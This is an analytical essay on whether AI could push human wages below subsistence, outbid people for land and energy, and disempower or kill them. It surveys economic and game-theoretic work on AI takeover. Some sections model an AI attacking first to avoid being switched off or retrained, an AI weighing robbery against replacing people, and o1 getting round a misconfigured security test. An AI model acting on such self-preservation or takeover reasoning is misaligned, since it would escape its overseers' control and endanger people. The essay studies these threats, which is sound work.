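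The argument requires computing power to stay scarce for reasons that don't also affect people. Smith thinks it may, because the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of chips. But Smith accepts that if companies could get more computing power simply by using more energy, they might profit by letting people starve and running more AI. In a new introduction to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, reposted in 2026, Smith stressed that the economic danger is AI using up the land and energy people need, and supported some legal limit on data centres.

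Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a robot costs $40 an hour to rent and sews 20 shirts an hour, each shirt costs $2, so a person who sews four an hour can earn at most $8 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, each shirt costs five cents and the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour, or $2 for a ten-hour day. If the price of a radio also fell from $2 to five cents, an hour's pay would buy as many radios as before. Food might not get cheaper, though, because growing it takes land, and robots can't make more land. If a day's food costs $3, the person can't live on the wage, even with a comparative advantage in shirts.

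*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds a similar ceiling on wages in a model in which AI can do all economically valuable work. Wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage also doesn't determine how many jobs there are or who gets the gains.

The principle also assumes that each side keeps its own resources. While people keep their land, trade with machines can't make them poorer as a group, because they could refuse to trade and carry on as before. But a worker who owns no land and buys all their food doesn't have that option.

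### How far could wages fall?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every job. Barnett expects machinery, buildings and railways to be scarce at first, because AI workers could multiply faster than the equipment they need. In the long run, Barnett expects the scarce resources to be land and energy, which investment can't increase.

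Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to one. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is aY/L. By the same reasoning, the rent on a hectare is cY/W.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI increased labour and capital a hundredfold and technology stayed the same, output would rise 63-fold and wages would fall by 37%. A 58% improvement in technology would restore wages. Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years, though not for ever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

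Wages would fall much further when measured in land. Rents would rise 63-fold while wages fell, so a year's pay would rent only a hundredth as much land as before. Better technology can't change this, because it raises wages and rents by the same percentage in the formula. It would help only if it let farmers feed people from less land.

American cropland rents for around $400 a hectare, so the 0.2 hectares that feed one person cost about $80 a year, a trivial sum for someone earning $60,000. If AI made the workforce a thousand times larger, the same land would cost a third more than that person's wage. For someone who earned $2,000 a year and started with the same rent, the land would cost their whole wage once the workforce was 25 times larger. A robot population that doubled every year would grow 25-fold in less than five years.

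Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger put a floor under wages. When pay fell too low, workers died, and the shortage of labour pushed pay up again. Barnett points out that AI workers would remove this floor if they cost less to run than it costs to keep a person alive. The survivors' wages would not recover, because machines would do the work of those who had died.

### Machines that multiply

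The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described in 2018 how such an economy might develop if AI systems worked for themselves and people couldn't enforce ownership over them. They drew on Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. People and machines both use resources to produce more of their own kind. Raising a child takes about as much food and space as it ever did, while the cost of making machines keeps falling.

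People would benefit at first. Machines would mostly buy materials that people have little direct use for, such as silicon, and would supply cheap goods in return. As the machines multiplied, they would price people out of land and energy, much as Moravec had predicted. The human population could then shrink without a famine. Couples who couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children might have fewer of them, making each generation smaller than the last.

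Korinek and Stiglitz also suggested that a government could tax land rents and compensate everyone who had lost out. This could work because landowners gain whatever tenants lose through higher rents, and a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Another possibility was to give people land and energy rights that they couldn't sell. Many would otherwise be tempted to sell to machines, which could earn more from the land and might be more willing to wait for their returns.

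American history suggests that the ban would have to be permanent. From 1887 the United States divided tribal reservations into individual plots, which the owners could not sell at first. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. The government sold most of the lost land as "surplus", but after the restrictions ended, owners sold some 27 million acres of individual plots or lost them over unpaid taxes.

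### A land auction

How soon machines would outbid farmers depends on what each side could earn from a field. Suppose a good hectare yields five tonnes of wheat a year, worth $1,150 at $230 a tonne. If seed, fertiliser, machinery and labour cost $750, the farmer can pay up to $400 in rent. A solar farm on the same hectare would generate about 876 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $26,000 at $30 each. That is 23 times the value of the wheat, but a solar farm also costs far more to build and run. If those costs come to $23,000 a year before rent, the solar company can offer about $3,300 in rent, or eight times the farmer's limit.

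Farmers still have nearly all the world's cropland because a solar company also needs a permit, a grid connection and a buyer for its electricity, and most fields lack at least one of these. Each new solar farm also lowers the price of electricity in sunny hours. In this example, if the price fell from $30 to $26, the company would have nothing left to pay rent.

Rising food prices would also slow the conversion. If converting fields to solar panels pushed wheat to about $800 a tonne, farmers could match the solar company's offer. A person living on wheat alone needs about 270 kilograms a year, which would then cost about $220 instead of $62. Most people in rich countries could easily afford that, but it would take a fifth of the income of someone living on $3 a day.

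A machine industry would supply the missing buyers, and it could build its factories beside the solar panels instead of waiting for a grid connection. Competition between solar companies would keep electricity prices close to the cost of the panels as long as there was cheap, empty desert to build on. Farmland would come under serious pressure only after the deserts filled up.

If machines were then willing to pay $100 per megawatt-hour, a solar company could offer nearly $65,000 a year for a hectare. Wheat would have to sell for about $13,000 a tonne for a farmer to match that offer. At that price, a year's wheat for one person would cost about $3,500, more than three times the income of someone on $3 a day. But anyone who owned 0.2 hectares could rent it to the solar company for about $13,000 a year and buy wheat with part of the money. People with neither land nor another income that kept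 up with rents would go hungry.

Markets have contributed to famines before. Smith says cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that many victims of the Bengal famine of 1943 starved because they couldn't afford food, not because it was much scarcer than usual. Sen also argued that functioning democracies don't have famines, because governments that face elections have a strong reason to prevent them. Smith similarly expects most governments to limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before they let people starve.

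### What happened to the horses

Writers who doubt that comparative advantage would protect people often point to working horses. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). By 1958 it had fallen 87%, to fewer than 3.4 million (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, US Department of Agriculture). Much of the early decline probably came from farmers breeding fewer animals, since the number slaughtered for animal food in 1940 equalled only 6% of that year's fall. In 1956 the number slaughtered, mostly to feed dogs and cats, equalled 49% of the year's fall.

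Each farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed. American horses and mules took up 93 million acres in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed cropland for other crops and the pasture mainly for cattle. Tractors ran on oil, so they didn't compete with horses for oats. Feed became cheaper, but horses still needed stables and daily care, and tractors did the work for less. Machines that ran on sunlight could leave people worse off than the horses were, because food would become more expensive while wages fell.

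Farmers used both horses and tractors for decades. Olmstead and Rhode suggest that earlier studies misjudged this because they ignored how the spread of tractors affected the prices of horses and feed. An old horse can be worth keeping if it becomes cheap enough. People might likewise keep their jobs for a long time by accepting lower and lower pay, so low unemployment would not show that they were safe.

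The number of horses later recovered somewhat, and the United States had about 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people now keep horses largely for entertainment, and that people may go on paying other people for entertainment, sport and company. But nothing guarantees that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone who needs one.

The comparison fails mainly because horses had no control over what happened to them. They couldn't own a field, vote or draw a pension, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. Children and pensioners already live without wages, and so could everyone else if they had another income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also receive income from other sources, such as investments.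 So Barnett's forecast about wages does not mean he expects people to starve.

### Living on capital

Investment income would do little for most people, since the poorest half of the world's adults currently own only about 2% of its wealth. Those who do own capital might also lose power. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares them with the landed aristocrats who owned most of Europe's capital before the Industrial Revolution and lost most of their power over the next century or two. Much of the new wealth came from new factories and railways. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had few chances to invest. Today's index funds also miss much of the growth in new companies, because they mostly hold established ones.

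Some commenters objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the families that kept their titles, not those that revolutions ruined. Where aristocrats declined peacefully, they still lost relative power, but few of their descendants went hungry.

A relative loss can still lead to hunger if the supply of something essential is fixed. Suppose that people's investments grow by 5% a year while the economy and the price of land grow by 20%. After 20 years people would have 2.7 times as much money, but they could buy only 7% as much land with it.

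The aristocrats' history may also be a poor guide to who would lose. Their land became less important as industry grew, but in Korinek and Stiglitz's account land eventually becomes the scarcest resource. Landowners might then do very well, while people with cash savings or shares in the wrong companies might not.

### Firms without people

If people owned all the machine-run companies, at least some people would receive the profits. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes how profits might stop going to people. In its scenario, idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations in finance or manufacturing, hoping they will be more open or efficient than firms run by people. Similar corporations then take up mining, oil drilling and forestry.

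Such firms could eventually trade mainly with one another. A mine might sell copper to a solar panel maker, which sells panels to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. If the firms could supply everything they needed among themselves, they could ignore a strike or a boycott, and people would lose what Critch and Krueger call their "trade leverage". No one person would have decided to create this economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. Critch and Krueger expected its pollution and use of resources to endanger people unless the leading firms agreed to provide something like welfare and environmental protection.

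This answers the objection that firms would have no customers if people had no money, but only if the firms reach full closure, with machines doing every job in the chain. Until then, people who make a vital part can still demand a share. The firms would also need a legal right to own themselves, or owners who let them keep their profits.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, accepts that successful "A-corps", a possible form of AI-run company, would accumulate resources. But it argues that governments could redistribute the gains, and that people would still be able to vote and regulate AI. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about farmland, these safeguards fail because robots can also vote and soon outnumber people.

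### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose political power even if machines never got the vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60% of national income and consumer spending for about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI took over these roles, people could still vote and shop, but they would have much less power to make a government or company meet their demands.

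People could lose land and food this way even if no AI seeks power. A company that insists that people make its decisions loses business to a faster rival that leaves them to AI. The rival spends some of its profits on lobbying and advertising, which help it win laws and public support for more automation. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

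Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Machines might outbid people for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things for them because other customers pay better. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction.

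There is some evidence from countries that live on oil, where governments depend less on citizens' work and taxes, and many give citizens little say. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the "intelligence curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument that AI could have the same effect across every industry. *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

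Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens few political rights but many public jobs and subsidised services, so people in an oil state can have little power and still be well fed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which shows that strong institutions can prevent even the loss of power. But every oil state still relies on human soldiers and police, who might refuse to fire on a hungry crowd, and a state with robot police would have less reason to fear such a crowd.

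### How critics responded

The philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Every feedback loop in their account makes the problem worse, and none leads people to organise against it. Jedlička expects social movements, political conflict and differences between countries to change the course of events, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. Local campaigns against data centres are an early sign that this is right.

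Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection, arguing that companies profiting from automation would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. That explains how opposition could fail, but not why it should fail everywhere. A slow change also gives opponents years to win an election, although they may not try if no single year looks bad enough.

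A reader who commented on the online announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and evidence. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, which replies to critics more generally, says that many readers accept the economic argument but avoid its implications for governments and culture. It says some turn to details, such as whether machines will ever replace human masseurs, and others treat the idea as a retelling of a familiar story. This may be true of some critics, but it doesn't provide the detail the reader wanted. It is still unclear how many years disempowerment would take or which countries it would affect first.

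Some critics also argue that the danger depends on misaligned AI or on a few people seizing power. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, it could invest their money and warn them when they were losing influence. Such advisers would help people who had money to invest, but they couldn't give land to people who didn't own any.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) argues that dependence on AI need not lead to permanent disempowerment. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to take them back. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. By that test, a country that let AI run its farms but could still replace the managers and change the law would not be permanently disempowered.

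### When would property rights hold?

Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work. If machines did all the work, a person who lost their shares or benefits could not earn wages instead, so they would depend much more on the government to protect their income.

Governments have often changed property law at the expense of people with little power. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 acts enclosing open fields and commons, which covered about a fifth of England. Many villagers lost grazing and firewood that their families had relied on for generations. This was legal, and for most of that time few villagers could vote.

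People's property would be safest if elected governments still controlled the courts and police, and if enough voters owned land or shares to defend property rights. But those rights alone wouldn't feed people who owned nothing, and they would protect a machine's title to a wheat field as firmly as a farmer's. People without property would need benefits funded by taxes, or limits on what machines could buy. Several countries already restrict foreign ownership of farmland, and they could extend those laws to companies run by AI. This would be easier now, while no such company is rich enough to lobby against it.

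Competition between countries could weaken taxes on AI, because a company can move its computing to wherever taxes are lowest. Land can't move, so a tax on land is much harder to avoid. A land tax could pay for people's food even if wages fell to nothing, provided that machines still had to obey the law and couldn't take the land by force.

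## Would a stronger machine rob people or trade with them?

A land tax works only on machines that pay it. An AI strong enough to ignore the tax collector could also take the land by force, but its victims may fight back, run away or stop producing anything worth stealing.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that these costs could restrain even a superintelligence that gave no weight to human welfare. Thompson draws on economists' studies of autocrats and bandits, who were also far stronger than the people they lived off. In the model, an AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

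### When people can punish theft

In the simplest version, the AI first decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, perhaps by cutting its electricity supply. These numbers are invented, but they follow Thompson's ranking of the outcomes.

| | AI's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI buys the zinc | 30 | 20 |
| AI steals it and people do nothing | 100 | −80 |
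| AI steals it and people punish the AI | −50 | −40 |

We can solve the game by starting with the last decision. After a theft, people lose 40 if they punish the AI and 80 if they don't, so they punish it. Because the AI can work this out in advance, it expects to lose 50 by stealing and gain 30 by buying, so it buys.

Whether the AI steals depends on how much people would lose by punishing it. If they would lose 200, perhaps because the AI would black out a city in return, they would let it keep the zinc, so it would steal. The AI would also gain from small thefts. People who had lost only 10 wouldn't give up 40 to punish it, so it might take farmland one field at a time. People could deter this by punishing the first small theft at a loss, but only if the AI believed they would keep doing so.

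### Rivals, monopolists and payment in advance

Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. If it takes everything, people move much of their production to a rival's territory. Suppose that taking everything gives the AI 100 tonnes in the first year but only 20 a year after people have left, while it could take 40 tonnes every year without driving them away. Over ten years, it would get 400 tonnes by taking the smaller share, compared with 280 by taking everything.

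The choice depends on the AI's patience. Let d be the value it places on a tonne next year, as a fraction of a tonne now. It does at least as well by holding back if

d ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

where S is the first year's haul from taking everything, T is the steady yearly take, and s is the yearly take once people have left. With these numbers, d must be at least 60/80, or 0.75.

People gain from fleeing to a rival AI only if it takes less from them than the one they left. An engineer who moves to another territory keeps her skills, but a farmer has to leave the field behind, so competition between AIs would protect skills better than land.

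If one AI controls all territory, nobody can flee. Thompson answers this case with the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 distinction between roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever it leaves. A stationary bandit controls the territory and can take from it every year, so it gets more by taking only a share and leaving people a reason to keep working. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but kept other bandits away.

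An AI in this position faces the same calculation as before. If people make 100 tonnes a year, it can take everything once, after which they produce little, or tax them at 40% indefinitely. It might cap its tax rate to encourage them to produce more. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people instead, but expects a patient slave owner to provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raised output. This would give the owner no reason to provide for people too old or too ill to work.

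Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on what it could do with the zinc. If its industry doubled every year, a tonne invested now would become two tonnes next year, so a tonne that arrived next year would be worth only half as much as one it had now. In that case d would be 0.5, and the AI would do better to take everything at once, however long it expected to last. With these numbers, taxation would be the better choice only once growth had slowed to about 33% a year or less.

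In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to preserve future output. People can still protect themselves by keeping little that is worth stealing. They produce only enough to live on, and the AI must pay in advance if it wants more. Suppose that buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI, doing something else is worth 30, and robbing people of their small stores is worth 5. The zinc arrives only after the AI has paid, so the AI will buy it if it values a tonne later at least 60% as much as a tonne now, since 60% of 50 is the 30 it could get by doing something else. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise seize their stores.

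Thompson took this version from the economist Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa just before colonial rule, where travelling traders were strong enough to plunder villages but often paid the villagers in advance for goods. The villagers were protected only because the traders couldn't force them to work. In the Congo Free State, from the 1890s, officials forced men to collect rubber by holding their wives hostage until they brought in enough. An AI with robot guards could do the same, but the model doesn't include that option.

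Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly threaten to punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. These conditions tend to occur together. An AI too strong for any government to punish might well have no equals for people to flee to, and the fast growth that made it so strong would also make it short-sighted.

### If machines can do the work themselves

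People survive in these examples because they produce something the AI wants. The AI can buy from them, rob them, tax them or ignore them, but it can't remove them and use their land, power and mines itself. Thompson justifies this with comparative advantage, since an AI's attention might be worth more in designing spacecraft than in mining zinc. That is a good reason to leave the mine to people while attention is scarce, but an AI that can copy itself is likely to run short of land and energy, which people also use, before it runs short of attention.

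Suppose robots could run the same mine with the same land and power. If they produced 30 tonnes a year after replacing their own worn parts, the AI would do better to keep taxing people, which brings it 40 tonnes a year. If they produced 60, the AI would gain 20 tonnes a year by replacing people. Suppose also that removing the people and building the robots would leave the AI with a net loss of 100 tonnes, after counting what it could seize. An AI with a d of 0.78 would value all the extra output, now and in future, at about 91 tonnes, so it would leave people in place. An AI with a d of 0.9 would value it at 200 tonnes and replace them.

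Patience therefore makes the AI less likely to rob people but more likely to replace them. With these numbers, it would take everything if d were below 0.75, tax people if d were between 0.75 and 0.8, and replace them if d were above 0.8. If the robots produced 45 tonnes instead of 60, it would replace people only if d were above 0.95, so people's safety would depend on how far the robots outperformed them.

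The rents that solar companies could offer for farmland give a rough idea of how productive people would have to be for an AI to earn as much by taxing them as by renting out their land. With electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour, one person's share of cropland might rent for $660 a year. The world economy produces about $14,000 per person a year, so a tax of about 5% could match that rent. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the rent would be about $13,000. The tax would then have to take more than 90% of the average person's output, leaving about $1,000, less than a third of what a year's wheat might cost at such rents.

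Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, for instance by polluting. People could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would need something the AI wanted. It would have no use for their products and could take their land, so they could mainly offer not to resist.

### Why people don't trade with ants

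Sceptics about trade with a superintelligence often point out that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, rejects the usual explanation that ants have nothing to offer that people couldn't simply take. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase away other insects or check a foundation for rot. People can't take these services by force, since killing the ants wouldn't get the work done.

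Ants would also be cheap to employ compared with an American cleaner, who costs about $35 an hour. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so Grace guesses they might work for $5. A colony of meat ants can strip perhaps 70 grams a day from a small carcass, which is more than the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh.

Grace concludes that people don't hire ants because people can't tell ants what to do or rely on them to keep a bargain. Even a simple deal would help both sides, such as people putting a plate of honey in the garden if the ants left the house. An AI could talk to people, so the main obstacle to trade with ants wouldn't apply to trade between AI and people.

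Better communication doesn't guarantee a fair exchange, though. Beekeepers can't negotiate with bees. They take honey and often give the colony sugar syrup to help it survive the winter. This is closer to Olson's stationary bandit than to trade, and a beekeeper who could give the bees orders might take more. Trust could also remain a problem, because if a few people out of eight billion sabotaged its machines after a deal, an AI might decide that dealing with people wasn't worthwhile.

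Soares replied to Grace in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He argued that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same material into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse.

The argument that an AI would use people for their atoms is unconvincing if taken literally, because the atoms in a human body are worth too little. It is stronger if the AI instead puts the land and energy that support people to other uses. Ants face the same problem in Grace's example. If a small robot could clean the cafeteria for $2 a day, nobody would pay ants $5 to do it, however well they could talk.

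Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, but doubts that this must happen as soon as AI becomes powerful. An AI might be able to defeat every army while it still needed people to maintain its chip plants, and trade could keep people alive during that period. After that, an indifferent AI would pay people to move aside only if this cost less than removing them, so they could demand less as its weapons improved.

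### Would legal rights make peace pay?

Companies own their AI systems and can delete them at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes violence between AIs and people more likely. A company will want to switch off or retrain an AI that pursues its own goals, and will legally be allowed to. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect the AI to attack have a reason to shut it down sooner.

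Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace. For people, "attacking" includes switching the AI off or changing its goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

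If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So it attacks either way. People face the same choice, and both sides end up with 1,000. Threatening the AI with punishment makes no difference, because it already expects people to destroy it.

A legal right not to be switched off might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. In their example, people still put the AI to work for their own ends but treat it better, so the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and people get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a war, which would give it 1,000. But if exploiting a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than 3,000. They would do better to leave the AI alone, and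 it would then attack. The AI would also know that people might withdraw the right later.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. Courts could then enforce thousands of ordinary bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each bargain would make both sides slightly better off, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace. A contract not to destroy each other would not work, because no court would be left to enforce it.

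Suppose trade were worth an extra 200 a year to each side. An AI that attacked people who had left it alone would gain 2,000 compared with peace, but it would give up the trade. If it valued future years as much as the present one, attacking would leave it worse off if it expected more than ten years of trade. But a side that expected to be attacked would still do better by attacking, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. So the gains from trade could make peace stable, but they wouldn't be enough to bring it about, because each side would also have to believe that the other wanted peace.

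Trade hasn't always created that confidence. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible case of a country fighting early because it feared a rival's growing strength. People could have the same fear about AI systems that improve every few months. Salib and Goldstein answer that both sides gain from trade, so people would lose more by attacking an AI with the right to trade than one with a right that benefited only the AI.

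Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for AI of "moderate power", roughly human-level systems that might lose a war with people. A much stronger AI might not need people or be at risk from them. Even moderately powerful systems could legally outbid farmers for land if they had property rights. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make regulation easier, because an AI with property has something to lose and a court can fine it. A law limiting how much farmland AI systems could own would then be enforceable, as long as the systems remained weak enough for people to sue them.

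It's also unclear who would build AI systems with rights. AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, discusses whether companies could profit from them. A company that spent billions on training an AI would want a share of its earnings. The company would build something it could own instead if that share were too small, but the AI would have little to gain from keeping the peace if the share were too large.

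### An AI that can't control its own agents

An AI might also hold back because gaining power would put its goal at risk. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It lacks the abilities to take over the world's resources, and might have to get them by creating another AI that specialises in gaining power. The new AI would be stronger than the first and might keep the resources for itself. The first AI would therefore face the same control problem that people face with AI, and might decide not to create the specialist.

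Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, likewise argues that a goal-seeking AI's incentives to improve itself are less straightforward than the classic arguments assume. An AI that cared about its present goal would have reason to fear a cleverer successor with a different goal. Thompson rules out this deterrent by assuming that the superintelligence can control any agents it creates.

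We should expect an AI to be more cautious the more it already has. Suppose it controls 1% of the world's resources, and a specialist would win it the rest if loyal but leave it with nothing if disloyal. If the AI only wants as many paperclips as possible, it should take the gamble whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%. An AI that already controlled half the world would need a chance above 50%. So the argument gives us least reason to expect caution from an AI with little to lose, including one that expects its owners to delete it next week.

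Gans also acknowledges in VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* that the argument assumes an AI must rewrite itself to improve. If it could gain power without doing so, or were certain that it could control what it built, it would have no reason to hold back. Gans thought the greater danger was that a person would deliberately build an AI whose goal was to acquire power. Such an AI would already be a specialist in acquiring power, so it wouldn't need to create one.

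## Would machines that could take everything leave anyone alive?

An AI that no longer needed people's work and wasn't threatened by their resistance could still let them live, since people need very little compared with what the solar system holds. Whether anyone survived would depend on whether the AI had a reason to leave them even that little, and on how hard it is to kill off a species that lives on every continent.

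### The price of sunlight

Suppose that machines enclosed the Sun in solar panels but left a gap so that daylight could still reach the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius (r) of 6,370 kilometres at a distance (d) of 150 million kilometres. Its share of the Sun's light is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

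The gap would therefore deprive the machines of about 4.5 parts in ten billion of their energy. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that the same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Yudkowsky was answering people who expect superintelligences to ignore the Earth because the solar system is so large. Its size means an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth, but that matters only if the AI has some wish to spare it.

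Keeping people alive without the rest of nature would take even less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But feeding people with so little energy would require machines to make food far more efficiently than crops do.

If an AI enclosed the Sun with panels inside the Earth's orbit, people would starve because their crops would have no light. The Earth might not freeze, though Soares expected it to, because the panels would give off most of the energy they absorbed as heat, and some of that heat would reach the Earth.

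An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts and never enclose the Sun. Yudkowsky replies that companies would not stop at building such an AI. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. He gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that was supposed to break into a computer program during a security test. The program had failed to start, so o1 found a badly configured part of the test system, started the program itself and had it print the answer. This shows persistence at an unfinished task, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would take the last half a billionth of the Sun's light when doing so meant killing everyone.

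### Soares and Christiano

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI with no concern for people would take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's. He also thought that taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them building a rival.

Christiano replied that Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that its resources would increase by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would therefore outweigh the gain, but a slight preference for their deaths would lead the AI to kill them.

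Christiano also thought that a moderately advanced machine civilisation could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested giving every person several superintelligent guards, which would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. These arguments are convincing for an AI in full control of a large industry, but less so for the first months after a takeover, when the AI might have few robots to spare and people might still have laboratories and weapons.

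Soares accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build an improved version instead of leaving existing people as they are, and he counted such replacement as death. He compared the AI to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning wild animals so they no longer suffer. Christiano thought there were many ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it, and knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that ruled them all out.

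There is little evidence to settle this. Christiano's examples of kindness that takes little effort or sacrifice all come from humans, who evolved among others whose goodwill they needed. Today's AI systems may pick up some concern for people from human writing, but nobody can yet tell how much of it would remain in a superintelligence, or whether it would be for the people who already exist.

Christiano still expected billions of deaths in about half of AI takeovers. He thought war between AI systems was the most likely cause. A fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over, because it had to carry out a threat or couldn't otherwise be sure they were harmless. An AI might also have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as a preference for turning the Earth in particular into a data centre.

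### What a month's delay costs

For an AI, the main drawback of sparing people is probably the delay. Waste heat from the fastest possible expansion could ruin the climate, so an AI that wanted people to survive on the Earth's surface would have to build more slowly or move its industry into space first. Christiano guessed that the delay would be about a month.

An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a month. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year, which reduces the reachable volume by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion. A month's delay reduces it by about one part in 66 billion.

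A month's pause can be decisive when an AI system has a rival. Suppose two AI systems have industries of equal size and one pauses for a month to protect the climate. If industry doubles every year, the system that kept going ends the month 6% larger. If industry doubles every week, it ends up nearly 20 times as large and can probably take whatever it chooses. The two systems could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, but each would need a way to check that the other had paused. One commenter on Soares's post warned that AI systems able to make such deals might also divide everything among themselves and leave people out.

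A month's delay would also matter to an impatient AI. If it valued next year's results 10% less than this year's, waiting a month would reduce the value of everything it hoped to achieve by nearly 1%, hundreds of millions of times as much as the lost galaxies would. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, points out that impatience also gives an AI less reason to attempt a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people immediately.

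### How many people would die?

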